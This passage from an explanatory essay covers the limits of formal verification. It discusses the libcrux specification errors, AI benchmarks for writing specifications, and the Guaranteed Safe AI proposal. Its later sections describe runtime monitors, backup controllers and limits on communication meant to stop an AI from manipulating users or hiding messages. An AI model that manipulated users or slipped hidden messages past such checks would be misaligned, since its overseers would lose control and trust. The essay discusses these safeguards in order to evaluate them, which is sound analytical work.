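Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, responded a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He explained that verification does not make a whole library free of bugs, and said that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He compared libcrux with HACL*, an older library generated from 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications. Users had more often found bugs in the supporting C code, which was about 1,800 unverified lines.

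Symbolic Software then claimed to have found three errors in material that Cryspen described as verified. One was in the specification of a rounding step. ML-KEM compresses certain numbers to d bits and later expands them again. Expanding a compressed number y means rounding 3329 · y / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then discarding the remainder:

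⌊(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Adding 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 4 and y = 0, the correct result is ⌊8/16⌋ = 0, but the specification gave ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104. Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

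The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit.

In the first two cases the program was right and the specification was wrong. According to Symbolic Software, all three errors survived because the default settings made the proof assistant, F*, accept the relevant proofs without checking them, much as Lean accepts a `sorry`. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the modules as verified. An attempt to complete the proofs would have failed and exposed the mistakes, because correct code does not satisfy a specification that requires a different output. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

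Bhargavan's claim about verified code can therefore be true if "verified" means that a machine has checked the proof. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen's documentation used the word more loosely, and based on the evidence Symbolic Software gives, the complaint is justified.

Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi later raised the total to 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had verified and in whether they routinely ran the proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) acknowledges that Cryspen has fixed two of the later findings and credited their discoverer.

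### When AI systems write the specification

AI systems have become good at proving programs correct when somebody else supplies the specification. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model fills in missing proof hints for programs written in the verification language Dafny. The best success rate rose from about 68 to about 89 percent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Writing both the program and its proof is harder. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 38 percent of 4,006 such tasks in Lean.

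Neither test shows whether a model can turn a plain-language request into the right specification. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) and two Lean benchmarks, *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were designed to include this step. *VERINA* tests code, specifications and proofs separately and together. Its check of a specification starts with an attempt to prove that the specification accepts all correct outputs and no others. That attempt is rarely conclusive, so the check usually falls back on tests. *CLEVER* is stricter. A model must prove its specification equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person, and then write a program that provably satisfies the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed one of *CLEVER*'s 161 problems.

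In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems by CLEVER's own rule. The agents also reported errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every one. In fifteen of the errors, the specification used "and" where it needed "if ... then", the mistake described earlier for odd perfect numbers. For another 13 problems, the agents' specification differed from the reference, but both were reasonable readings of the request.

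Sosso and colleagues let each agent work from its own specification, and counted a success if the specification was a defensible reading. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems that were possible. This figure needs some caution because the agents judged which readings were defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts. The true success rate probably lies between the two scores.

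| Test | Source of the specification | Check on the specification | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Supplied | None needed | About 89% |
| CLEVER, 2025 | AI system | Proof of equivalence to the reference | 1 of 161 |
| CLEVER, 2026 | AI system | Proof of equivalence to the reference | 59 of 161 |
| CLEVER, 2026, own specification | AI system | Agents' judgement, with human inspection | 151 of 157 |

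Proving a program correct is a poor test of its specification. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references without noticing anything wrong at that stage. CLEVER's equivalence test has a loophole too. It asks for a proof that any program f meets the first specification on every input exactly when it meets the second:

∀f, (∀x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x, Q(f, x)).

Suppose P requires an output that is both even and odd, and Q requires an output smaller than itself. Then "f meets P" and "f meets Q" are both false for every program f, so the two specifications count as equivalent.

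A high verification rate may include programs with no real specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had checked that the programs were well formed and terminated, but not that they did what the user wanted. The prompt's example had no postcondition either, so the fault lies in using the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

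Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Between 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. In their simplified example, a program should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct result for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

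When a model is given both a written requirement and a faulty program, the program may lead it to specify what the code does rather than what the user asked for, according to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026). A proof would then show that the program meets a specification that includes the bug.

### Proposals to require proofs of safety

Some researchers want to use these methods to reduce the dangers of AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose devices that operate only under conditions set by formal rules, with proofs that nobody can bypass the rules. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would make only sequences on an approved list.

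Both men also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a broader proposal to place three components between a powerful AI system and the world. A world model describes what each action could cause, a safety specification describes what must not happen, and a verifier checks each proposed action against both. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of at most 1 percent that a machine overheats.

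Suppose an AI system controls a machine whose temperature is 40°C and must stay below 50°C. The world model may not predict the exact temperature, but if it correctly limits the rise to 3°C a minute, the machine will be at 49°C or below after three minutes. The verifier can therefore approve a three-minute plan. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and possibly more. But if a blocked pipe lets the temperature rise by 5°C a minute, the machine can reach 55°C in that time, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

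Andrew Dickson makes this his main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and physical reality. A proof can close only the gaps between formal objects.

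Safety may be harder still to specify, because "causes no harm" has no agreed formal definition. People disagree about whether harm includes offence, lost jobs or a small risk to many people, and about how to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit. Young argues from information theory, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of harm must be incomplete. Even if this is correct, it does not rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as a temperature limit.

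Supporters of the proposal rely on such narrower properties. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that specifications would list the states a particular system must avoid and need not define everything people value. It denies that the approach promises complete safety. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

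The proposal also includes a monitor that compares the world with the model. In the example, a reading of 45°C after one minute would show that the limit of 3°C was wrong, and a simpler backup controller could take over. This helps only if the backup can still stop the rise in time. One design therefore verifies that the backup could recover from any state the next few steps might reach, which is easier than verifying the whole plan.

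A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, and called the hope for useful over-approximations "risible". The first point is too strong, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. The second is harder to answer for complicated systems, because a model that allows for every possibility may rule out almost every useful action. For example, the proposal's supporters suggest testing whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, but concede that banning all such viruses would also block some helpful gene therapies.

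People are the hardest part of the world to model. The proposal is partly meant for AI systems capable of manipulating their users, but another reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Supporters would restrict what such a system can communicate. If it must prove that its solution is the only one, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. This works only for problems with a single correct answer, so it can't be used for most advice, writing or design.

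Supporters also argue that every approach to AI safety has to express what people want, and that outsiders can at least inspect a formal specification. That is an advantage over goals a model learns in training, which are harder to inspect. But the inspectors have to be able to read both the specification and the world model, and notice what is missing.

### Eliciting and testing specifications

Researchers are developing tools to help people notice what a specification leaves out. *VerusEval* (2026) tests AI-written specifications for Rust programs on pairs of inputs and outputs. It calls a specification complete if it accepts every correct pair, and sound if it accepts only correct pairs. For the input [3, 1, 3], a specification of sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [1, 3]. The specification "the output is in order" accepts both, so it is complete but not sound. In one of the benchmark's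 examples, a program had to choose a shortest list from a set. The AI-written specification fixed the length of the result but didn't require the result to be in the set.

A finite number of pairs cannot establish that a specification is right, but a single wrong verdict reveals a fault. *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses this feedback to identify which clause is too weak or too strong, so that a model can revise it.

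Other errors come from ambiguous requests. Sosso and colleagues recommend having a language model look for ambiguities and resolve them before anyone writes the reference. For the sorting task, the model might ask whether repeated numbers should stay in the list. A user who wants a list of customer numbers may well prefer [1, 3] to [1, 3, 3], and no proof could show which one the user wants.

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a person checks the question. Tools can show that person better examples, but somebody still has to label each one as acceptable or not. Anyone can do this for a sorted list, but for a rule about harm, people would disagree about some of the labels. They would have to settle those disagreements before a specification could be right.
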